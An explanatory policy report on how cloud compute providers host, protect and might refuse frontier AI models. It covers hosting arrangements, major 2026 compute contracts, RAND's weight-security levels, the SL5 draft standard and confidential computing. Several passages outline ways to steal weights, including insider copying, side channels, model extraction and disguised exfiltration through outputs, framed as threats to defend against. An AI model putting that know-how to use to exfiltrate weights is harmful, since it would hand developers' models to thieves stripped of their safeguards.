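# Compute Providers as Guardians of Model Weights and as Refusers of Risky AI Models

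## What compute providers are and what they hold

A compute provider is a company that owns or operates data centres and makes their computing power available for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The few very large ones, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Their customers include AI developers, the companies that train models and normally own them, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some companies are both providers and developers. Google, for example, trains its own Gemini models and sells computing power to competing developers.

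Developers rent computing capacity largely because of cost. Advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the upfront cost is so large that developers often rent instead. A developer that rents therefore keeps its most valuable property on someone else's machines.

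That property is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the chips apply the weights to a user's prompt to produce an answer. Training and inference both need the weights in the machines' memory, so a company that hosts either one has a copy in its building. Anyone who takes a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, remove its safeguards and retrain it for other purposes.

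Anthropic spends more on training models than on serving them to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

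Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. There is no need to steal these weights, and nobody can recall them once they are published. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Claude and Gemini are closed, which means outsiders can send them prompts but cannot obtain the weights. The weights stay private only if every company with a copy keeps it secure.

### Four ways of hosting a model

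Clouds "host" models under arrangements that differ in who controls the weights, who operates the model (starts it, stops it, puts filters around it) and who can read what users type. These arrangements differ even between two products that offer the same model on the same company's cloud.

| Arrangement | Example in late 2026 | Who holds the weights | Who operates the model | Who sees the prompts |
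|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare infrastructure | Anthropic on chips that SpaceX owns | The developer controls them, on the compute provider's machines | Developer | Developer |
| Managed model service | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The compute provider, in accounts closed to the developer | Compute provider | Compute provider; for certain models the developer too |
| Developer's own service on a cloud | Claude Platform on AWS | The developer controls them, on the compute provider's machines | Developer | Developer; the compute provider gets billing and identity data |
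| Model hub | Hugging Face | The hub, and everyone who has downloaded a copy | Whoever downloads the model | Whoever runs the downloaded copy |

The table describes the normal course of business, but a company with physical access to the machines may be able to read more than its contract allows, unless the hardware prevents it.

With bare infrastructure, known as infrastructure as a service, the compute provider supplies machines, power and network, and the customer installs its own software. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed a series of such deals with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts them at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, for capacity on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Anthropic has written its own software to assign jobs to chips across its suppliers. A compute provider in this position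 knows who pays and how heavily the machines are used, but has to infer what the job is.

In a managed model service, the compute provider offers a catalogue of models, runs them itself and bills the customer. According to *Data protection*, part of AWS's documentation for its Bedrock service, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where Bedrock is available. (AWS uses the phrase "model provider" for what is here a developer.) The developer delivers its model, and AWS makes a deep copy of the developer's inference and training software in those accounts. The Bedrock team owns and runs the accounts, and the developer has no access to them, including the logs and customers' prompts. A developer on Bedrock has therefore handed over a working copy of its model that it cannot inspect, and if a customer misuses the model, AWS is normally the only party in a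 position to notice.

There is now an exception for prompts. AWS's *Data retention* lists a setting under which Bedrock retains a customer's inference data and shares it with the developer, and certain models are available only to customers who turn it on. Security analysts at Securosis said this broke an explicit deal, since regulated companies had chosen Bedrock precisely because the developer would never see their data. They have a point about the promise, though the sharing applies only to the models that require it. The sharing also lets the developer see some of how people use its model, which it otherwise can't see on Bedrock.

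In May 2026 AWS (2026) announced a second way to buy Claude through AWS, called Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates the service, and customers reach it through their AWS accounts. AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing. At launch, AWS said that customer data was processed outside its security boundary. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic now uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store prompts and outputs, though it may still use other infrastructure for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026. Claude can therefore be in an AWS data centre under both products, but AWS operates it and processes the prompts on Bedrock, while Anthropic does both on Claude Platform. Customers might hardly notice this difference, but it largely determines who can switch off a model and who would see misuse.

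A model hub only stores and distributes model files. A developer uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face, and other people download them and run the model on machines they choose. The hub can remove a file, but it plays no part in how people use copies they have already downloaded, and as a hub it doesn't receive their prompts. Managed services also offer open-weight models. Google Cloud's catalogue, Model Garden, includes them alongside Google's own models and closed models from other developers.

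### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Among the leading developers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build their own data centres, while younger companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to rely on others, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* explains.

The contracts show how far OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies for computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed deals for AI computing power at face value, including optional maximums. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic for $671.5 billion; Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has $70.9 billion. Among sellers, Oracle and Microsoft have about $300 billion each. All of Oracle's share and most of Microsoft's comes from OpenAI. Amazon has $248 billion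 from OpenAI and Anthropic together. OpenAI's total is less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI has made no public filing.

The evidence on Anthropic is firmer because it published the prospectus for its public share offering in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic must pay its three main hosts minimum sums even if it doesn't use their machines: $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Totals for all its commitments vary widely depending on what the reporter counted. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while The Indian Express gives $895.4 billion through 2045. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end any of the three big contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Without such a breach, Anthropic could move its weights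 away from a host it no longer trusted, but it would still owe the minimum payments.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites day to day, while Anthropic leases the capacity for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Press accounts that describe this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres are therefore only partly right. Anthropic might no longer share its landlords with a rival AI business, but people outside the company would still control physical access to the buildings.

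Sales of AI models have spread across clouds even faster than hosting. Microsoft had exclusive rights to distribute OpenAI's models until April 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. Since then OpenAI's models have appeared on Amazon Bedrock, and in October Google Cloud began offering three of them, including the flagship GPT-6 Astra, in a private preview for selected business customers. Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026) reports that the models run on dedicated Google infrastructure and that every request passes through an isolated gateway. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google processes the requests and plans to add confidential computing, which uses hardware meant to keep data unreadable to the machine's operator even while in use.

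All three big cloud providers sell Claude. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

When several clouds offer a model, customers who lose access on one may find it on another, so one provider's refusal has less effect than it did when each developer had a single distributor. But every cloud that runs the model itself needs a copy of the weights, and on Bedrock there may be copies in several regions. More companies therefore have to protect the same weights against attackers who range from amateurs to the intelligence services of the most capable states.

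Compute providers are seldom neutral toward the AI companies they host. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, promised up to $15 billion more, and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%. Google has invested about $23 billion and holds at least 6.6%. Bloomberg calculated these percentages, as reported by Hindustan Times, and Amazon's excludes convertible notes that could become a further 11%. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and was an early backer of OpenAI. All three sell AI products that compete with those of the companies they host. Google, for example, supplies computing power to OpenAI while competing with it in search and chatbots, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to make models and Codex available through Google Cloud*. SpaceX also competes with companies it hosts, since its AI arm makes the Grok models.

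Anthropic treats this as a business risk. In the prospectus it describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and Forlini quotes its worry that they could put their own computing needs first, or learn things about its operations that help them compete. Some reporting supports this worry. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports, based on a leaked version of the filing, that Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly see it as a rival. A compute provider that turned away a model on safety grounds would also have these commercial interests, so outsiders would have trouble telling its motives apart.

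### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

In March 2024, when far fewer of these contracts existed, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers as intermediaries to regulate AI. Their precedents were airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding when the rules require it, and banks, which take similar steps against money laundering. On this view, compute providers stand between the state and a small number of very large customers, and they already collect much of the relevant information for billing.

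The proposal gives them four roles:

- As securers, they protect weights, algorithms and training data from theft, and protect large deployments from attacks that could take down services across a country.
- As record keepers, they retain high-level information about who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities, what sort of work is running, and some properties of the AI systems involved.
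- As enforcers, they restrict or cut off computing power for customers or workloads that break the rules. The paper's examples include refusing to deploy an unlicensed model and disabling a system that behaves like a computer worm.

Heim and colleagues thought compute providers could do most of this with techniques they already had. From billing and basic technical data, a provider could probably tell whether a large job is training or inference and estimate how much computation it has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the training or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

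The rest of this report covers the first and last roles. It discusses record keeping and verification only to the extent that refusal depends on them, since a provider cannot sensibly turn away a model it knows nothing about.

The scheme has to be extended slightly to fit the market of late 2026. Heim and colleagues excluded ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider, though they added that the same roles could be useful there. Bedrock and its equivalents are now a major channel for the most capable models. On these services, the provider knows far more than it does on bare infrastructure, since it deploys the model itself, knows exactly which one is running, and processes the prompts. Heim and colleagues' enforcer also mainly carries out government rules. A provider can refuse a model it judges too dangerous even when no rule requires it to, but it then needs its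 own grounds for refusing.

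## What protecting model weights requires, and which part falls to the provider

### Why weights are worth stealing

Model weights are expensive to make but can be copied for almost nothing. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind the model. To run the model, the thief then needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

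Many of the safeguards on a closed model are separate from its weights. The developer filters prompts, watches for misuse and suspends accounts, but none of these measures apply to a stolen copy. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but a thief can remove those refusals with further training. The developer also can't get the file back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports RAND cites are about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

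Copying model weights takes little time. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each taking up one byte, fills a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second moves that file in 800 seconds, just over 13 minutes.

Even so, a terabyte of weights is easier to guard than a secret that fits on a page, which is partly why RAND concentrated on weights. Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them could leak it from memory. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole weights file, so the developer can require people to use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to transfer, which gives someone a fair chance of noticing.

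### Five grades of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use or, failing that, if enough of the experts vouched for it. RAND then defined five grades of attacker and scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each grade was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. It used those scores in setting five security levels, one for each grade of attacker. A defence against a vector generally belongs to the lowest level at which the matching attackers scored above 1 with that vector.

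| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more skilled hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, encryption where practical, the ordinary data centre of a cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, guards and visitor logs, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
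| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, a narrow interface for using them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, protection against eavesdropping, four independent layers |
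| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

A layer of defence is independent if it still holds when another fails. The number of layers needed rises steeply because states can collect zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. In RAND's comparison, an attacker with fifty zero-days can get through monitoring software and a couple of backup defences that would stop an attacker with two.

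Protection against insiders begins at SL3. A system at SL2 is not expected to stop an employee with access from copying the weights, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer has to reduce the number of people with access. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

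The step to SL4 matters most for compute providers. Up to SL3, a developer can do much of the work through software and staff policy. At SL4, RAND wants specialised hardware, rather than software or general-purpose hardware, to enforce limits at critical points. That may require changes to how data centres are set up, which a developer that rents its machines can't make alone. SL4 also calls for vetting investors and others with influence over the developer. For Anthropic, these would include Amazon and Google, two of its main hosts.

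The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and they are least certain at the top. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 would hold against anyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not currently possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

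Strong security in one area also doesn't make up for weak security in another. RAND gives the example of a well-defended system whose owner keeps a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere. This matters for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run on several clouds. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as secure as they are on the least secure host.

### Dividing the work between provider and developer

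Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the provider protects the premises with locks, cameras and guards, updates firmware (the software built into a device) and disposes of old machines safely. It also runs firewalls and other network defences, and isolates tenants (customers who share its infrastructure) from one another. The customer is responsible for what it controls: its accounts, staff and permissions, and the code it runs. Many providers supply tools for this, such as encrypted storage and access management, but the customer has to use them properly.

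RAND wrote for AI developers and did not divide its nine categories of attack between developer and host. Applying the usual division to a developer on bare infrastructure gives roughly this result:

| Category of attack (number of vectors) | Main defender | Provider's part | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Both | Patch firmware and the software that runs the machines | Patch everything it installs |
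| Compromising credentials (4) | Developer | Protect its own administrators' logins, offer strong login tools | Protect staff and service accounts |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Provider | Build and maintain the cloud's identity and encryption systems | Check any systems it adds |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Developer | Clear leftover data from old hardware | Configure storage correctly, keep track of every copy |
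| AI-specific attacks (5) | Developer | Isolate and patch accelerators | Vet AI software, watch for users trying to copy the model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Provider | Guard against wiretaps and leaked signals | Encrypt traffic, secure its own offices |
| Physical access (7) | Provider | Secure the data centre | Secure offices, laptops and staff homes |
| Supply chain (3) | Both | Vet chips, servers and contractors | Vet code and vendors, including the provider |
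| Human intelligence (5) | Both | Vet and monitor its own staff | Vet and monitor its own staff |

By this count, the provider is mainly responsible for 14 vectors and the developer for 12, and they share responsibility for the other 12. These counts are a poor measure of risk, though, because attackers use some vectors every day and others hardly ever.

A secure data centre is not enough, because a thief with a valid password or key gets in even when the guards, firewalls and encryption all work as intended. According to Google Cloud figures that RAND cites, weak passwords account for nearly half of all security incidents on Google Cloud customers' accounts. Researchers have also found dozens of administrator keys for AWS accounts in public software packages, where companies and universities had left them by accident. Only the customer can prevent most of these mistakes, though a provider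 can make them harder to commit.

Side channels are physical traces of a computer's work, such as its power use or radio emissions, from which an eavesdropper can reconstruct information. Protecting against them falls more to the provider, because a developer renting space in the building has little control over the walls, wiring and power supply. Many experts think side channels carry too little data to leak a whole set of weights, but an attacker may need only the encryption key. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract keys from outside a room.

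The main defender against AI-specific attacks depends on who operates the model. In model distillation, a user asks a model a great many questions and trains a copy on the answers. In model extraction, a user works out the weights from the answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, through ordinary customer access. Anthropic can watch for these attacks on a service it runs itself, while on Bedrock the job falls mainly to AWS. The provider always has to keep tenants' work on the chips separate. A flaw called LeftoverLocals, which researchers disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights.

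With a managed model service such as Bedrock, the provider takes on most of the developer's responsibilities for protecting the weights. The developer remains responsible for the quality of the software it delivers and for the copies of the weights it keeps elsewhere.

Some attacks are too powerful for either company to stop. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Private guards cannot be expected to hold off an army, so a provider's best defence is to choose carefully which countries it stores the weights in.

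### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

RAND outlined SL5 but left much of the engineering open. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill in the detail. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore deals with what takes years to prepare, above all buildings, chips and staff.

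The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. To protect against this attacker, it calls for keeping the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a small group of machines within a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so even an attacker who gets past every other defence can't extract the weights in a useful time.

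The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. That condition is hard to meet for a busy public service. If the service produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, its output is four megabytes a second, and a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in about three days by disguising it as ordinary answers. RAND's experts had already disagreed about output limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Both views make sense if the first group had research systems in mind and the second had public ones.

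The draft avoids the problem by covering only a network for development, training and the developer's internal use, which outsiders cannot reach. It is meant mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose model is worth more in its own laboratory than on sale. A model that customers use through Bedrock or Google Cloud could not meet the draft as written. RAND had similarly concluded that serving the public at SL5 would require further research.

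The data centre's owner would be responsible for most of the construction work. The protected rooms follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them. Every entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorised person in. The racks that hold the enclave's machines must reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance, including a vendor's repair technician, needs an escort. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add such features at short notice. Data centres under construction now will still be in use in 2029, so providers are already deciding which of them could ever qualify.

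The rules on moving weights could be even harder to accept. They bar enclaves at different sites from connecting over a network, and they require transfers too large for the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media such as drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they list it as an open question. A developer like Anthropic, which spreads its work over several suppliers' machines, would have to reorganise how it trains or stop spreading its most sensitive models this way.

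SL5 is therefore some years away. The draft describes some of its requirements as significant departures from current practice. Its acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the compute provider Fluidstack, but being named there doesn't commit them to its contents. Claims to have reached a lower level are also hard to check, because RAND offered its levels as guidance rather than as a compliance regime. A developer or cloud provider that says it has reached SL3 is therefore assessing itself unless it lets an outsider test the claim.

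### Research secrets are harder to contain

Besides its weights, a developer has techniques and know-how worth stealing, which make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover them. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that stole the latest methods could save years of work but would still need its own chips and data to train a model.

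These secrets are short and spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal them in one conversation. An output limit that would delay the theft of a terabyte of data for months would not stop someone from taking a secret that fits in a paragraph. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated human threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information and systems so that few people know a whole method.

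The five insight levels from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build on the weight levels. To protect its methods, a developer must first secure its weights to a suitable level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. It must then add measures for people and documents. They think most leading developers might already be taking the steps at the lower levels. The highest two levels would restrict researchers' travel and communication, and may need government support.

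A compute provider can do less to protect a developer's secret methods than to protect its weights, because it cannot control what the developer's researchers tell other people. But the provider does hold some of those secrets. For example, the developers' software that AWS keeps for Bedrock may show how they make their models run efficiently, so a break-in at the provider could expose methods as well as weights.

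### Are compute providers well placed to protect weights?

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers are well placed to protect model weights because they control the buildings, spread the cost of security over many customers, have commercial reasons to keep clients' data safe and, in some cases, already hold classified material. Each reason is at least partly true, but together they support a weaker conclusion than they seem to.

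Physical control is the strongest of them. If the provider leaves a door open, a developer in another city can do little about it. Even so, guards and locks address only a small part of ordinary data theft. RAND cites records of more than 20,000 US data breaches, almost 12% of which had a physical element. Those records cover every kind of organisation, and a state that wanted a particular model might well go to more trouble. Security also varies between data centres. At one in Chicago, robbers overpowered the guard and stole servers in the fourth break-in within two years. Controlling the building has a drawback too, because it puts the provider's own staff close to the machines.

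A large provider can afford better security than most of its customers can. Heim and colleagues point out that AI companies using the same provider all benefit from its investment. They are also all exposed when its security fails. In the Storm-0558 attack, hackers obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook service, and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. ChaosDB, an attack on Microsoft Azure, made it possible to take over clients' accounts remotely. In the SolarWinds breach, which spread through a software supplier, the attackers forged tokens for Microsoft's cloud and got into their victims' cloud resources. None of these cases involved model weights, but all of them undermined the systems that control access to customers' files.

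Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a careful customer on a security-conscious cloud is probably safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from state-backed hacking groups. That is about SL2 on RAND's scale. The big clouds may have improved since then. But the assessment assumes that both the provider and the customer do their part, so a provider whose customers are careless would fall short of even that level.

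Providers' commercial incentive to protect weights has grown since 2024 along with the size of hosting contracts. A provider that let a customer's weights escape could lose such a contract and would have trouble signing the next developer. But it would bear only part of the damage. If criminals used the stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with the provider or the developer. A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing theft.

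Security also competes with convenience. RAND observes that vendors often keep supporting outdated devices at the expense of security, because customers who lose access complain at once, while weak security may go unnoticed for years. It also notes that Microsoft took months to properly fix a flaw called ProxyNotShell, even though attackers were exploiting it on a large scale. Measures at SL4 and SL5 would slow down researchers and raise costs, so a provider has little reason to offer them until a developer asks and agrees to pay for them, or the law requires them.

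Experience with classified data is useful but easy to overrate. The SL5 Task Force plans to base its complete standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's security baseline for clouds that hold secret information, so a provider that already meets that baseline would have less left to do. But RAND lists breaches at several US intelligence agencies, and one of its experts put the number of unintended communications on supposedly isolated classified networks at about 300 a year.

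Some protections for government secrets are also not sold on the open market. Only the US government and its contractors can get encryption devices with the National Security Agency's highest certification or use the government's Trusted Foundry programme for making chips. Large cloud providers are already contractors, which gives them an advantage over most developers, but a contract for government work may not cover a private company's weights. The draft relies on private background checks and monitoring instead of government clearances. The provider's technicians would have to pass this vetting to enter the protected rooms without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the attackers they have in mind.

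## Protecting weights from the provider itself

Staff vetting can protect a developer against a dishonest technician at its host. It helps much less if the host's managers want the weights, since they decide who works in the building and what the cameras record. The developer also has to trust the host to keep other tenants out and to resist governments that demand a copy of the weights or try to steal one.

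Employees sometimes steal, even from companies with a good reputation for security. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Those were Google's own secrets, but a cloud company's administrators may also be able to reach its customers' secrets. The threat from states is harder to measure. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes a study according to which all the new US data centres for AI are vulnerable to Chinese spying. A government with legal power over a host might not need spies, because it could order the host to hand over the files.

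Hosting a model on several clouds adds to these risks, partly because the chips differ. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and that each type has its own security design. Anthropic therefore can't protect every copy in the same way.

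### How confidential computing works

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and while they travel between machines, but the weights currently have to be readable somewhere on the machine that runs the model, because the chip needs the unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company) and Anthropic, they are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

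Confidential computing confines the readable weights to a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. Neither the machine's operating system nor the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, can read the enclave's memory. Debugging tools, which could otherwise reveal what a program is doing, don't work inside it. The hardware can also issue a signed report that identifies the software in the enclave, which is called attestation.

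In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights reach the enclave in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file on the host's cloud. A key service, which is a system for guarding encryption keys, holds the key.
2. The developer and the host agree on a program that will load and run the model, and they compute its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
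3. The host starts the program in an enclave. The hardware computes the fingerprint again and signs a report that contains it, along with a public key that the enclave has just created. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the enclave can unlock it.
4. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The host's network carries this message, but the host cannot open it.
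5. The enclave unlocks the key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The program contains no weights or keys, so it doesn't have to be secret. The developer, the host and the customers can all inspect it.

Large models run mostly on accelerators rather than on a machine's main processor, so the protection has to cover accelerators too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's method. The GPU starts up in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts the connections between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds.

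Suppose a hospital uses such a system to summarise a patient's record. In the strictest version, the hospital's software first requests the enclave's signed report and checks it, then encrypts the record so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The record stays encrypted as it passes through the host's network and ordinary software. The enclave decrypts it and re-encrypts it to send to the GPU, which applies the weights to produce a summary. The summary returns to the hospital the same way. The host's administrators can tell that a request arrived and that the machine was busy, but they can't read the record, the summary or the weights.

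### What the design leaves to trust

Attestation shows which program the hardware loaded but not whether that program is safe, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chip maker AMD's version of the technology, points out. For example, a bug in how the program reads prompts could let an attacker take the weights from inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code. They also recommend that each party build the program from that code independently and check that the results are identical, since a party that built it alone could add a way to leak data. When someone finds a flaw, the key service must stop accepting the old version. Otherwise an attacker could run that version, pass attestation and receive the key.

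The developer must also decide who runs the key service, because encrypting stored weights does little to protect them from a host that controls the key. The easiest choice is the host's own service, which can often check attestation reports automatically. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could then bypass the rules and use the key to decrypt the weights. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account could do the same by editing the rules. The developer could instead run the key service on its own machine, but would then have to build a secure service and protect its connection to the host. A third option is to create and keep the key inside the enclave. This is the hardest option to engineer, and RAND's 2024 framework requires it at SL4 and above.

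The chip maker has to be trustworthy as well, because the scheme depends on its signature. A thief who obtained the signing key could forge a report, and the key service would then send the decryption key to a fake enclave. A government might also force the chip maker to help. Still, the company that signs the reports for AMD or Nvidia hardware usually doesn't run the data centre, so a dishonest host would need either the chip maker's help or a flaw in its product.

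That separation is missing on Nitro, AWS's system for running virtual machines. According to Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine transcript of a talk by AWS engineers, the reports are signed with an AWS key that only Nitro systems can use. AWS therefore designs the system, vouches for it and runs the data centers. It did have an outside firm, NCC Group, examine the design, and its terms of service promise that its operators have no access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders have difficulty verifying such restrictions.

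Even a perfect enclave would protect the weights only while the model runs in it. The developer may still have an unencrypted copy from training, or a forgotten backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copy once the model is ready, or training inside an enclave from the start so that not even the developer can read the weights. The encrypted file needs guarding too, since a thief could keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

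The host can also still switch the model off under confidential computing, but it can't see as easily what it is running, which makes it harder to decide whether to refuse a model.

### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

Cloud companies advertise confidential computing mainly as a way to protect customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as separate from protecting the weights, and a system can do either without the other. For example, a host that decrypts each prompt before passing it to an enclave that protects the weights could read the prompts but not the weights. Conversely, a host could run an open-weight model in an enclave to keep prompts private, even though the weights are already public.

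Protecting customers' privacy and protecting a developer's weights also differ in who checks the attestation report. A customer who wants privacy needs to know that the program won't save or copy a prompt, while a developer needs to know that it won't leak the weights and must be able to withhold the key if the report is wrong. A privacy guarantee to customers doesn't give the developer that assurance or control over the key.

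Amazon's Mantle, the system that runs models on Bedrock, shows the difference. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that no AWS staff can log in to the machines or read customers' prompts and answers. AWS has left out the usual remote login tools, manages the machines through automation, and allows only signed and verified software updates. For the services that handle weights, it adds signed measurements from a security component called NitroTPM. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that every Bedrock model runs on Mantle. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights".

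This probably makes it much harder for an individual AWS employee to steal the weights, but it is less clear how well it protects them from AWS as a company. In its public account of Mantle, AWS doesn't say who holds the keys to the weights, or whether a developer can check the measurements and cut off access if they are wrong. Developers can't enter the accounts that hold their weights, and AWS presumably approves the software updates itself, so it could in principle approve one that gave it access to the weights. Developers may have negotiated further protection in private contracts.

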